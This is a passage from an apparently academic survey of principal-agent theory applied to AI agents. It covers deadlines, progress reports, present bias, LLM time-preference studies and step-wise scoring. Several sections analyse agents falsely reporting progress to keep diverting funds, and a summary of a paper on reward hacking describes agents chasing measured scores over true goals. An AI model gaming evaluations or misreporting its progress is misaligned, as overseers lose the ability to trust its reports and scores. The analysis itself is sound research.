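All of these agents would rather avoid work or keep the money. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, instead considers an agent that wants to succeed as soon as possible but searches too narrowly. At any time, it can continue with approaches it has already thought of or come up with a new one at a cost. Each approach is either valid or flawed. The problem is either easy or hard, which determines how quickly work on a valid approach leads to a solution.

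When an approach fails, the agent may not know whether the approach was flawed or the problem is hard. If it knows how hard the problem is, it never returns to an approach it has dropped. If it doesn't, failures on new approaches suggest that the problem is hard, so the old approaches may have deserved more time. The best policy then alternates between new and old approaches, and the agent works longer on each one before it looks for another.

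Suppose a principal pays the agent a share of the value of success. The agent bears the whole cost of finding new approaches but receives only part of the benefit, so it tries too few and spends too long on each. Wu finds that if both sides know the difficulty, the best share starts high and falls over time.

A small example shows why frontloading helps. Success is worth 100, and there are two periods. The agent's current approaches give it a 20% chance of success in each period, and working on them costs it nothing. Adding new approaches costs it 6 and raises the chance to 40% in that period and any later one. There are two ways to get the agent to add them at the start:

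- A prize of 30 for success in the first period and nothing later costs the principal 12 on average.
- Equal prizes in both periods have to be 21.4 each and cost 13.7 on average.

The early prize is cheaper because an early success is better evidence of a broad search. Trying new approaches doubles the chance of success in the first period, but raises the chance that success comes in the second only from 16% to 24%. A large prize in the second period would also give the agent a reason to delay broadening its search.

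In Wu's model, the share falls towards the cost of a new approach divided by the chance that the approach is valid. This is the lowest share at which the agent would ever look for a new approach, and the principal wants the agent to keep finding them. With a cost of 0.5, a chance of 0.85 and a success worth 1, the limit is 0.59. The principal has to commit to the falling share, because if it could set the share only for the present moment, it would offer the same share throughout.

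Learning about difficulty has the opposite effect. To isolate it, Wu considers an agent that has one approach, knows it is valid, and decides only whether to work on it. As the agent works without succeeding, it becomes more pessimistic, so the principal has to raise the share to keep it working.

When both forces are present, the share can change direction more than once. In one of Wu's examples, there is a 5% chance that the problem is hard, and a hard problem takes 60 times as long on a valid approach. The share first falls, as it would for an easy problem, then rises as the agent begins to suspect the problem is hard, and eventually falls again. The result covers only schemes under which the agent adjusts its search smoothly, so it excludes deadlines.

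### Why set a deadline for a feasible project?

A deadline makes sense when failures suggest that a project is hopeless. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, show that a principal may also need one when everyone knows the project can succeed. If the principal could see effort, it would fund such a project until it was finished.

The simplest project needs one breakthrough. Suppose the breakthrough is worth 12 and takes a month of work on average, with the same chance of arriving at any moment while the agent is working. Funding costs the principal 2 a month. The agent can secretly divert the funds, which gains it 1 a month but stops all progress.

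With no deadline, the agent could divert the funds forever. With a deadline of T months, it could gain T by diverting them throughout, so working must pay it at least that much on average. The cheapest scheme pays it 1 + T − t for a breakthrough after t months. The 1 compensates it for the funds it gives up while working, since a breakthrough takes a month on average. The remaining T − t compensates it for ending the project early, when it could have kept diverting funds until the deadline.

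The best deadline here is 2.3 months, which gives the project a 90% chance of success. Beyond that point, extra time isn't worth its cost to the principal. The project has only a 10% chance of still running, and work then creates 10 a month in value after funding costs, so a later deadline adds value at a rate of 1 a month. It also adds 1 a month to the agent's rent. In general, if breakthroughs arrive at rate λ and are worth Π, funding costs c and diversion is worth φ, the deadline is

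T = (1/λ) ln((λΠ − c)/φ).

Green and Taylor note that this deadline depends on the agent gaining from diverted funds. If the agent merely disliked effort and could not succeed without it, the principal could reach the ideal outcome with no deadline. A model trained with a penalty per token is closer to this second case because it gains nothing by keeping a task open, whereas a provider paid by the token is closer to the first.

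### Progress that only the agent can see

Now suppose the project needs two breakthroughs in sequence, each with the same average time and funding cost as before. Only the second has any value, and the principal can't see the first. An example could be a research project whose early findings only a specialist can judge.

A single deadline now stops motivating the agent near the end. With a tenth of a month left, an agent that hasn't made the first breakthrough has only about a 0.5% chance of making both. The reward would have to be about 21, more than the project is worth, for working the remaining time to be as good for the agent as diverting the funds. So the agent gives up before the deadline while the principal continues to pay.

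The principal would like to stop funding an agent that has made no progress by then. But if it asks for a progress report and stops the project after a "no", the agent will answer "yes" and divert the funds for the time that remains. Such reports are common among people: in a 2006 survey that Green and Taylor cite, 86% of software practitioners had encountered false reports. (A later section covers false claims of completion by AI agents.)

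Green and Taylor's solution uses a soft deadline, a date at which the agent has to report but may continue without progress. In the example, it works as follows:

1. For the first 1.9 months, the principal guarantees funding and asks for no reports.
2. At 1.9 months, it asks whether the agent has made the first breakthrough. If the agent says yes, it has another 1.47 months to finish. This is a hard deadline.
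3. If the agent says no, probation begins. The principal may end the project at any moment, at a constant rate of 0.68 a month. If the agent reports progress before that happens, it gets the same 1.47 months to finish.

The length of the hard deadline has to satisfy what Green and Taylor call the no-false-progress constraint. An agent that lies about its progress can divert funds for 1.47 months, which is worth 1.47 to it. An honest agent on probation has a 59% chance of making the breakthrough before the principal ends the project, and the second stage is then worth 2.47 to it. Its expected payoff is therefore also 1.47, so the agent gains nothing by lying. If the principal gave more time after a progress report without also making probation worth more to the agent, the agent would lie.

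An agent that has made the first breakthrough prefers to report it, because it has a good chance of finishing in 1.47 months and doesn't want to risk sudden termination. An agent without the breakthrough is more willing to take that risk because it would probably need longer anyway. The principal can therefore tell the two apart without checking either report.

Random termination is useful because the agent's prospects don't worsen as time passes. With a fixed end date, the time left would shrink until the agent had no realistic chance of making both breakthroughs. On probation, it always has 1.47 months for the second stage if it completes the first. The principal could also get an agent without progress to admit it by paying it 1.47 to leave, but that would end the project. With probation, the agent has the same expected payoff and finishes the project 46% of the time.

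Few funders announce random termination, but Green and Taylor point out that the rules of US grant agencies are often vague about the penalty for a late report, and this vagueness may have a similar effect. The principal can also draw the end date at random in advance and keep it secret.

The principal has to commit to this threat in advance, as with any threat to end worthwhile work. Committing may be easier for a program that controls an AI agent's budget than for a manager who has to dismiss someone.

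Green and Taylor find two ways to improve the scheme. One is to make progress reports slightly burdensome, for example by requiring paperwork. An agent that lies always bears this burden, but an honest agent avoids it if it finishes the project before the soft deadline. The burden makes lying less attractive, so the principal can allow more time after a report. The other is to make the first stage somewhat harder than the second, because the scheme gives the agent more time for the first. If either change goes too far, the principal is worse off.

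### When splitting a project pays

A principal that can see the first breakthrough can treat it as a milestone and reward it directly. *Execution vs. Training under Endogenous Deadlines* (Kim and Taylor, 2025) studies a principal that can choose between this two-stage route and a direct route that needs only one breakthrough, though a slower one. One of its examples is a software company that can use its existing codebase or first train its team in a new programming language. *Managing a Project by Splitting it into Pieces* (Kim, 2025) presents the same model as a choice of whether to divide a project into smaller tasks. Dividing it makes the agent's progress easier to monitor but can make the work slower and more rigid.

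The reward for reaching the milestone is more time. In the running example, the agent needs to gain 1 from the first breakthrough to make working worthwhile. An extra month before the deadline provides exactly this gain and also raises the chance that the agent finishes. If the principal couldn't verify the milestone, the extra month would be just as valuable to an agent that falsely claimed to have reached it.

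The table applies the formulas from the two models to a project worth 12 that takes two months of work on average. The funding cost and the agent's gain from diversion are the same as before.

| Type of project | Deadline in months | Chance of success | Principal's payoff | Agent's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 2.77 | 75% | 3.23 | 2.77 |
| Two stages, neither side sees the first breakthrough | 3.50 | 86% | 3.20 | 3.50 |
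| Two stages, only the agent sees it | Soft deadline at 1.90 | 85% | 3.29 | 3.37 |
| Two stages, both sides see it | 2.64, plus 1 after the milestone | 86% | 4.10 | 2.64 |

Letting the agent see its own progress helps the principal, even when the principal has to rely on the agent's reports. Green and Taylor prove this for every two-stage project that is worth starting. But the gain here is small, as is the gain from splitting the project when only the agent can see the milestone. Being able to verify the milestone is worth about 0.8 to the principal, mostly because it reduces the agent's rent.

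A verifiable milestone still isn't always worth having. The direct route has an advantage near the deadline, when one breakthrough is more likely than two. Kim and Taylor find that the best route depends on the value of the project relative to its cost. If both routes take two months on average, as in the table, their results imply the following:

- Below a value of 6, the principal can't profit from the project.
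- Between 6 and 6.6, it uses the direct route.
- Between 6.6 and 9.6, it starts with the two-stage route and switches to the direct route if the agent hasn't reached the milestone shortly before the deadline.
- Above 9.6, it uses the two-stage route throughout.

A more valuable project justifies a longer deadline, which leaves more time for two breakthroughs. It also makes the higher chance of success more important. For a project worth 8, the switch to the direct route comes only about six days before the deadline.

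The two-stage route may also be slower overall. With the costs in this example, the same pattern holds if it takes up to about 10% longer than the direct route. If it takes more than about 26% longer, the principal uses only the direct route for most projects. For very valuable projects, the principal starts with the direct route because it is faster, switches to the two-stage route in the middle to monitor the agent, and returns to the direct route near the deadline. Kim and Taylor leave out the cases in between, where the best order depends heavily on the details.

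They suggest this may explain why funders often divide applied research, such as drug development, into stages but support basic research with single grants. Applied research usually has a higher immediate return relative to its cost, which favours milestones in their model. This explanation is only tentative, because basic research may also be harder to divide into steps that an outsider can check. In the model, the milestone can be verified perfectly, and reaching it always brings the agent closer to finishing.

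## Procrastination by agents that overweight present costs

The agents in the last section delayed because they gained by waiting. An agent with present bias, meaning that it gives extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, may delay even when it would be better off working now. In the simplest model, the agent counts immediate costs and benefits in full and multiplies all later ones by the same factor b, which is less than 1.

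Suppose a job costs 8 today, the cost rises by half each day, and the deadline is five days away. If b is 1/2, tomorrow's cost of 12 looks like 6, so the agent plans to do the job tomorrow. But tomorrow the 12 counts in full, while the next day's 18 looks like 9, so the agent waits again. This continues until the deadline, when the job costs 60.75. The agent learns nothing new along the way, and each time it intends to wait only one more day.

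People's answers about money show a related pattern. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1981 study by Richard Thaler, which asked people how much money they would need later to make up for not getting $15 today. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. These amounts imply growth of 33% for a one-month wait but only about 1.6% a month over ten years, so no constant discount rate fits both.

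### Foreseeing the bias

In 1999, the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin compared two kinds of present-biased agent. A naive agent expects to follow its current plan, while a sophisticated agent knows it will be just as biased tomorrow and plans accordingly. The table shows how each agent evaluates waiting on each day of the example.

| Day | Cost of working now | Waiting, to a naive agent | Waiting, to a sophisticated agent |
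|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 12 | 9 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 27 | 20.3 | 30.4 |
| 4 | 40.5 | 30.4 | 30.4 |
| 5 | 60.75 | – | – |

On day 1, the sophisticated agent realises that it would also put the job off on day 2 and end up doing it on day 3, at a cost of 27. From day 1, that cost looks like 13.5, which is more than the cost of 12 for working immediately, so the agent does the job on day 1.

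Foresight can also leave an agent worse off. Suppose the same numbers are rewards, and the agent can collect only one of them. The naive agent plans to wait for the last reward, but gives in on day 4 and gets 40.5. The sophisticated agent knows it would give in on day 4, so it would not wait on day 3 either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so it takes the first reward, 8, immediately.

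### Kleinberg and Oren's task graph

Kleinberg and Oren's *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) represents a task as a graph in which each point is a state of progress and each link is an action with a cost. At every point, a naive agent estimates the cost of each route to the goal by counting the next action in full and multiplying the cost of all later actions by b. It takes the first action on the route with the lowest estimated cost, then repeats the evaluation from its new position.

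In one of their examples, b is 1/2 and there are three routes. Routes B and C share their first action.

| Route | Cost of each action | True total | As it looks at the start | As it looks after the first action of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 | – |
| B | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| C | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 | 10 |

The agent sets out on B, switches to C and pays 26, the highest total of the three.

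If the agent works for a reward at the goal and can quit, it may complete part of a task and then abandon it. Suppose the agent halves future costs and rewards, the first step costs 1, the second costs 4 and the reward is 7. At the start, the total cost looks like 1 + 4/2 = 3 and the reward looks like 7/2 = 3.5, so the agent begins. After the first step, the remaining cost of 4 is immediate and counts in full, while the reward still looks like 3.5, so the agent quits. An unbiased agent would have finished and gained 2.

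Kleinberg and Oren measure the damage by the cost ratio, the agent's total cost divided by the lowest possible cost. In the job example, the ratio is 7.6 with a deadline five days away, 58 with ten days and more than 3,000 with twenty. They prove that the ratio can grow exponentially with the size of the graph only if the graph contains a large copy of this pattern, a chain of points at which the agent can either finish the job or put it off. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (Tang, Teng and colleagues, 2014) shows that if the largest copy has k such points, the ratio is at most (1/b)^(k−1).

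The ratio is much smaller for some tasks. In *Present-Biased Optimization*, Fomin, Fraigniaud and Golovach (2021) consider an agent that has to choose a set of items, such as books that together cover a list of subjects. The agent always starts with the cheapest item in its current plan. Its cost ratio is at most the number of items it ends up choosing, because putting off an expensive book doesn't make it more expensive.

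### Bias that varies from day to day

If b is constant, the agent in the job example always waits until the deadline, however far off it is. Gravin and colleagues instead draw a new b at random each day. If b is 1 a third of the time and 1/2 otherwise, the agent does the job on the first day that b is 1. Its average cost falls from 60.75 to 21.3, although it still has a 13% chance of waiting until the deadline.

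Occasional unbiased days don't always prevent very high costs. In the homework example of Gravin and colleagues, the cost doubles each day, and two thirds of days are again biased, with b equal to 1/3. If the deadline is distant, the student waits only two days on average. But long delays add so much cost that the average cost grows by about a third with each extra day before the deadline.

The general result depends on the product of 1/b and the probability that the bias is at least as strong as b. If this product exceeds 1 for some level of bias b, there are tasks in which the average cost grows exponentially with the time available. If its highest value over all levels is z, and z is below 1, the average cost is at most 1/(1 − z) times the lowest possible cost.

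How much procrastination raises the agent's cost also depends on the task. If the agent can never end up further from the goal than it was at the start, its cost over n days is at most n times the lowest possible cost. If it can never lose progress and is sometimes free of bias, its average cost is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest, however long the task lasts. A principal can therefore limit the extra cost by making sure that delay doesn't undo earlier work.

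### Deadlines and intermediate rewards

Kleinberg and Oren use the example of a three-week course to show how a deadline can help. A student has to complete two projects during the course. A week costs the student 1 if they do no project, 4 if they do one and 9 if they do both. The reward for completing the course is 16, and b is 1/2.

1. In week 1, the student does nothing and plans to do one project in each of the other two weeks.
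2. In week 2, doing one project now and one later looks like 4 + 4/2 = 6, while leaving both to week 3 looks like 1 + 9/2 = 5.5. The student puts both off.
3. In week 3, both projects cost 9 and the reward looks like 8. The student drops the course.

If the instructor requires the first project by the end of week 2, the student does one project in week 2 and one in week 3. The deadline helps by removing the option to leave both projects until week 3. Removing an option would never help an unbiased student.

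Without the deadline, the instructor would have to raise the final reward to 18 to solve the problem. With it, 12 is enough. An intermediate reward works equally well here, for example 2 for finishing the first project by the end of week 2 and 10 for completing the course. A sophisticated student would need neither the deadline nor the intermediate reward. They would foresee dropping out in week 3 and do the first project in week 2 for a final reward of 12. An unbiased student would need only 9, so with any of these remedies the instructor must offer the biased student at least 3 more.

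*Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Albers and Kraft, 2016) gives an example where setting a deadline works much better than raising the reward. Alice can wash the family car on any of 100 days for a reward of 1 euro. Washing it on day i costs her i/50, because the car keeps getting dirtier. She multiplies future costs and rewards by b = 1/3, so each day she prefers to wash it tomorrow, until she gives up on day 50. If the family sets a deadline of day 16, she washes the car that day, because the cost is 0.32 and the reward seems worth 0.33 to her. Without a deadline, the family would have to pay her 6 euros, and she would wait until day 100.

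Rewards do badly here because Albers and Kraft attach them to states of the task, and a clean car is the same state no matter when she washes it. If the family could withdraw the reward after day 16, it would work as a deadline.

Splitting a task can also help. Kleinberg and Oren consider a group of naive agents with b spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a task costs 6 and the reward is 8, only the 25% with b of at least 0.75 will do it in one piece. If the principal splits it into a first step costing 2 and a second costing 4, 50% finish. With three steps, the best split raises this to 63%. In the best split, each step is harder than the one before, and every agent that starts the task finishes it.

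### Rewards that the agent never collects

A principal can also exploit a naive agent. In another of Albers and Kraft's examples, washing the car costs Alice 1 and cleaning her room costs 6. Her family wants only the car washed but offers her 10 for doing both. At the start, she values the whole plan at a net gain of 1/3, so she washes the car. Cleaning the room then costs 6 for a reward she values at about 3.3, so she stops and gets nothing. A sophisticated agent would foresee this and never start.

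Deadlines and intermediate rewards set by the principal can work on an agent that doesn't know about its own bias. Deadlines that the agent sets for itself require it to know about the bias, and rewards that it never ends up claiming work only if it is unaware of the bias.

Removing options can also keep the agent from reaching the goal. Kleinberg and Oren describe a graph in which the agent starts only because it intends to take an ambitious route, then switches to an easier one and reaches the goal. If the principal removes the ambitious route, the agent doesn't start. They compare this to someone who takes up the violin hoping to become a concert soloist and ends up a happy amateur.

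### Finding the best intervention

A computer can easily check whether a given set of rewards and options gets a naive agent to the goal by simulating the agent's choices. Finding the best set is much harder. Tang and colleagues prove that deciding which options to remove is NP-hard, as do Albers and Kraft. For a graph with 10,000 points, Albers and Kraft show that no fast method can guarantee a reward within 25 times the smallest that would work, unless every problem in the class NP can be solved quickly. Their own method guarantees a reward within 101 times the smallest for a graph of that size.

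Placing intermediate rewards is harder still. Even deciding whether the principal can get the agent to the goal without paying anything is NP-complete, so no fast method can guarantee a payment within any fixed multiple of the lowest possible. But Fomin and colleagues cite a result by Albers and Kraft that a fast method comes within a factor of two of the best solution if the principal can make options more costly instead of removing them. These results are about worst cases, and a designer can solve a small task like the three-week course by trying every possibility.

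### Deadlines that people set for themselves

Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch tested self-set deadlines in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002). The participants were 99 professionals who had to write three papers during a course at MIT. The instructor set evenly spaced deadlines for one class and let students in the other choose their own. All deadlines were binding, with a penalty of 1% of the grade for each day late.

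An unbiased student would gain nothing by choosing an early deadline, since a student can always hand in a paper early. Yet only about a quarter of the students who could choose put all three deadlines on the last day, which suggests that many foresaw their own procrastination. The students who could choose had an average grade of 85.7, compared with 88.8 in the class with evenly spaced deadlines, so they may not have restricted themselves enough.

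The two classes may have differed in other ways. In a second experiment, Ariely and Wertenbroch randomly assigned 60 proofreaders to different deadlines. Those with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, those who set their own came second, and those with a single final deadline found the fewest.

### Whether AI agents have present bias

Reinforcement learning usually discounts the future exponentially, so a reward t steps away counts δ^t times as much as one now. An agent that discounts this way doesn't reverse its plans, because its comparison of two dates depends only on the gap between them. It may still delay, so delay alone is not evidence of present bias. With δ at 1/2, the agent in the job example would also incur the cost of 60.75 at the deadline, but it would have planned to do so from the start.

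A planning horizon that moves with the agent can cause reversals. Suppose the agent in the job example counts only today's and tomorrow's costs. Putting the work off beyond tomorrow then seems to cost nothing until day 4, when the deadline falls within the horizon and the agent incurs a cost of 40.5. A language model whose context is too short to hold the deadline could make a similar mistake. Losing the plan itself would do less harm, because a consistent agent with the same information would make the same plan again.

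Language models might also pick up present bias by imitating people. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) ran a version of the marshmallow test 19,200 times with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each minute, the model could eat a marshmallow for a reward of 1 or keep waiting for a reward of 2 after 20 minutes. It waited to the end in 76% of runs, but this depended heavily on the character it was playing. In any minute, the odds of eating were 66 times as high for a child as for an adult. When the prompt gave neither an age nor a level of craving for sweets, the model almost always waited.

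The model ate at the first opportunity in 12.5% of runs, and in a further 11.6% it waited at first and ate later. Switching from waiting to eating looks like present bias, since the larger reward was closer by then. But random variation in the model's answers could also explain the switch, and in some runs the model had seen other agents eat.

Studies in which models choose between sums of money available at different times give mixed results. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found discount rates three to eight times lower in models than in people. Under the usual discounting formula, $100 in 100 days would be worth about $43 today to a person and $70 to $86 to a model. Reasoning step by step made a 4-billion-parameter model more present-biased but an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

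Such answers probably do not always reflect a preference about time. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave the smaller model a deadline that only one of two investments could meet, it chose the wrong one about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Several leading models chose correctly in at least 95% of cases. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models tested did not respond to delays and rewards as standard discounting predicts. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that two reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future.

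The evidence on present bias in AI agents is therefore thin. None of these studies tests whether a model that plans to do an effortful job at a certain time changes its mind when that time comes. Answers about money may also be poor predictors of what a model would do in such a job. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared three models' single choices with their behaviour in games of up to five rounds. In the single choices, the models gave their own payoff and a partner's about equal weight, but in the games they gave the partner's almost none. The study measured concern for others and the environment, not patience, but a model's stated patience may predict its behaviour in a long task just as poorly.

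## What the principal gains and loses by scoring each step

A principal may score steps to make effort more worthwhile for the agent, as when a client pays for a first draft as well as the finished report. A principal may also do so to make good behaviour easier to learn, as when a developer gives a model partial credit for a proof that goes wrong near the end. Some step scores speed up learning without giving the agent any new reason to work, while others change what is worth the agent's effort, sometimes for the worse.

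### When an extra signal is worth using

In 1979, Holmström worked out when a principal should base pay on something besides the result. According to his informativeness principle, an extra signal is useful when it contains information about the agent's effort that the result doesn't, even if the signal has no value of its own.

In one of the steps used earlier, work costs 1 and raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.75, so the principal must pay 2 per success, or 1.5 on average. Suppose the principal also checks the agent's log, and an agent that worked passes 90% of the time while one that didn't passes 30% of the time, whether or not the step succeeds. If the principal pays only when the step succeeds and the log passes, an agent that works is paid 67.5% of the time and one that doesn't is paid 7.5% of the time. A bonus of 1.67 is then enough to motivate the agent to work, and the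 average payment falls to 1.125.

A check that only reflects the result doesn't help the principal. Suppose 90% of successes and 30% of failures pass, regardless of effort. If the agent is paid only when it succeeds and passes the check, it gets the bonus 67.5% of the time with work and 22.5% without. The bonus has to be 2.22 to make the work worthwhile, so the average payment is still 1.5.

Holmström's agent is risk-averse, so even a slightly informative signal helps by reducing the risk in the agent's pay. When the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability, the principal pays only when the evidence of effort is strongest, so a signal helps only if it makes that evidence stronger. The principal must also be able to commit to its pay scheme. The investor in Bergemann and Hege's model can't commit, and it sometimes has more trouble when it can see how the entrepreneur uses the money.

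Scoring each step here lets the principal pay less, which doesn't matter to a developer that rewards with scores. Such a developer needs another reason to score steps, such as easier learning or a cap on the reward.

### Paying or stopping halfway

Zhang and Fang (2026), in *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design*, study a two-stage task. The principal sees the agent's position after the first stage but not its effort in either stage. The principal can pay the agent for reaching a good position or end the task after a bad one.

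In one of Zhang and Fang's examples, a teacher gains 5 if a student's program works. Preparing for a mid-term presentation costs the student 1.8 and gives a 90% chance of passing. A student who doesn't prepare always fails. After a pass, the program is certain to work. After a fail, it works 10% of the time unless the student makes a further, expensive effort. If the teacher rewards only a working program, the reward has to be 2.22 to get the student to prepare, and the teacher keeps 2.53. The student earns a rent because an unprepared student's program would still work 10% of the time. Zhang and Fang's scheme pays 2 for passing and 0.1 for a working program, which leaves the teacher 2.66. Without the 0.1, the teacher would keep 2.75 and the student would earn no rent.

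The other example shows how an employer can gain by ending a task early. The employer gains 10 if the task is finished. Early work costs the agent 8 and leads to a good interim evaluation 99% of the time, after which success is certain. An agent that skips the early work always gets a bad evaluation, but can then attempt a rescue that costs 4 and succeeds 60% of the time. Under a bonus for success alone, the agent prefers to skip the early work and attempt the rescue. Getting it to do the early work would take a bonus of 10.2, which is more than the task is worth, so the employer accepts the rescue and keeps 1.2. If the employer commits to ending the task after a bad evaluation, a bonus of 8.2 is enough to get the agent to do the early work, and the employer keeps about 1.8.

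The employer would regret carrying out this threat, as it would other threats to end worthwhile work. It could do without the threat by paying 8.08 for a good evaluation and nothing for success, which would leave it with slightly more, about 1.9.

How much the principal gains in general depends on what the halfway position reveals:

- If each final result can follow from only one position, seeing the position adds nothing to seeing the result.
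- If the position depends only on luck, paying for it doesn't help, but ending the task in bad positions can.
- If the position reveals what the agent did in the first stage, both methods can help, and the principal's payoff can be many times higher than when it pays only for results.

The second case depends on the model's restriction that the principal adds a payment for the position to a separate payment for the result. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and succeed without work, while the rest succeed only if the agent does work costing 1. A principal that must pay the same for both kinds of success pays 1 every time. One that pays only for success on hard tasks pays 0.5 on average, even though chance alone determines which tasks are hard.

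### Asking an expert for reports

A principal may have to rely on the agent's own reports about its steps. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) considers an expert who forecasts whether something will happen, such as whether a startup will fail. In each period, the expert can put effort into looking for evidence. The principal sees neither the search nor the evidence, and the expert can make evidence up. But the principal eventually learns what happened and can reward the expert accordingly. Because the reward is capped, the principal has to work out how to get the most searching from it, even if rewards cost the principal nothing.

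Whether an expert does research can depend on how each correct forecast is rewarded. Suppose a third of startups fail, and research gives the right answer 70% of the time. If any correct forecast earns 1, an expert who does no research predicts success and earns 0.667 on average. Research raises this only to 0.7, so the expert does it only if it costs less than 0.033. If a correct forecast of success earns 0.5 instead, while a correct forecast of failure still earns 1, the expert averages 0.333 without research and 0.467 with it. Research is then worthwhile at a cost of up to 0.133, because the lower reward makes predicting success without research less attractive.

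The best rewards therefore depend on what the expert currently believes, and a search that finds nothing can shift that belief. By asking for reports along the way, the principal can change the rewards as the belief shifts. The drawback is that lower rewards later on give the expert less reason to start. Li and Libgober prove that one final report gets as much searching as any other scheme in three cases:

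- Finding nothing doesn't change the expert's belief.
- Any evidence the expert finds settles the question.
- Only one kind of evidence can turn up, and it always points the same way.

Asking the expert for reports along the way can work better than asking for a single final report when evidence is inconclusive and can point either way, and when finding nothing shifts the belief slowly. In a numerical example, reports along the way can get the expert to search for up to ten periods as long as searching costs the expert no more than 0.0495 per period. With a single final report, the limit is 0.0408. The best scheme lowers some rewards over time, because if they rose, the expert could do nothing at first and invent evidence later.

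### Checking only some of the work

Step scores also cost money, so the principal may want to look closely only where a cheap first check gives a reason to. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a customer who can't see which model a provider uses. The customer commits in advance to a rule for when to pay for a second evaluation and how much to pay the provider after each outcome.

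The best rule was calculated from data on three OpenAI models answering 805 prompts. The cheap check was whether the answer was longer than 250 characters, and the expensive one was whether people preferred it to an answer from a reference model. The calculation assumed a preferred answer was worth $2 to the customer. The best rule pays $0.03 for a long answer without checking further. It runs the expensive check on short answers and pays $0.47 for those that people prefer. The customer keeps about $1.00 on average, 14% more than under the best scheme that doesn't adapt.

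In a second case, the customer runs two coding tests and can then run eight more. If the extra tests cost little, the customer does best to run them only when both of the first two pass. At a higher cost, the customer should run them only when both fail, and at a still higher cost, never. In both cases the provider chooses its model only once, so the calculations show what selective checking saves, but not how it would affect an agent that adjusts its effort after each check.

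Random checks can cost even less, but only if the payment for good work can grow as checks become rarer. Suppose good work is worth 2 to the customer and costs the agent 1, and only a check costing 1 can reveal it. If the customer always checks, it keeps nothing. If it checks a tenth of the time and pays 10 when a check finds good work, it keeps 0.9 on average. If it checks a hundredth of the time and pays 100, it keeps 0.99. Like Mirrlees's penalty, this scheme relies on increasingly extreme payments made with smaller and smaller probability. Saig and colleagues rule it out by requiring that a check can only reduce the payment, or by assuming that the customer can't commit to how often it checks.

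### Effort moves to what is measured

In the cases discussed so far, more effort has always been better. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an agent that divides its attention among several tasks, or among several aspects of one task. Rewarding one of them draws attention away from the others. The paper's main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests didn't measure.

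As an extreme case, suppose a teacher will work ten hours whatever the pay, and the value of the work is the hours spent on basic skills multiplied by the hours spent on creative thinking. Under a fixed wage, the teacher doesn't care how the time is divided and follows the school's request to split it equally, which produces a value of 25. Any reward for basic skills alone, however small, leads the teacher to spend all ten hours on them, and the value falls to zero.

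A fixed wage can therefore be the best scheme even when the principal can measure part of the work accurately. The harder it is to measure an agent's other tasks, the weaker the reward should be for the task the principal can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one agent and the rest to another, so that a strong reward for the measured tasks doesn't draw effort away from the others. Their agent divides its effort only once, but an agent that can see which steps earn points has the same reason to concentrate on those steps.

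*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this result to AI. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the principal wanted. In the paper's model, a task has several qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent has a fixed amount of effort and always uses all of it. It gives weight λ to the evaluation and 1 − λ to the principal's true goals. Under these assumptions, no unmeasured quality gets more effort than it should, and each typically gets less.

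For example, suppose two qualities matter equally, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and λ is 1/2. The evaluation gives the first its proper weight of 1 and leaves out the second. The agent then acts as if the first were worth 1 and the second 0.5, and puts 80% of its effort into the first. Total quality is 5% lower than with the equal split the principal would want.

Wang and Huang also claim that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever the evaluation weights it below its true value. This is wrong, because the budget is fixed and only relative weights matter. The first quality would still get 76% of the effort if the evaluation gave it a weight of 0.8 instead of 1.

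They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because pairs of tools can interact in ways that need separate evaluation. If each tool and each pair adds one quality to evaluate, ten tools bring 55 qualities and a hundred bring 5,050. An evaluation that covers five qualities per tool would cover 91% of them with ten tools, but about 10% with a hundred. This calculation counts every interaction equally, though many may hardly matter.

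The model also assumes that whatever the evaluation leaves out has no effect on the score. In response to the suggestion of a single overall score, Wang and Huang argue that one number loses most of the information about quality. Yet in the example, a single score equal to the sum of the two qualities would produce the ideal split. Accurately scoring the final result can therefore avoid a distortion that comes from accurately scoring only some of the steps. Because the agent always spends its whole budget, the model shows where effort goes but not whether the agent would coast or give up.

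### Learning from final results alone

A final score might seem to be a poor teacher, since it doesn't reveal which step went wrong. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that a learner can often recover the missing step scores. It starts with n recorded trajectories of H steps, each with only a total reward. It then looks for a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. If the true reward function is among the candidates, the error in predicting a new policy's average reward is at most a constant times

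H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ) / n),

where |R| is the number of candidate functions and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the recorded policy did.

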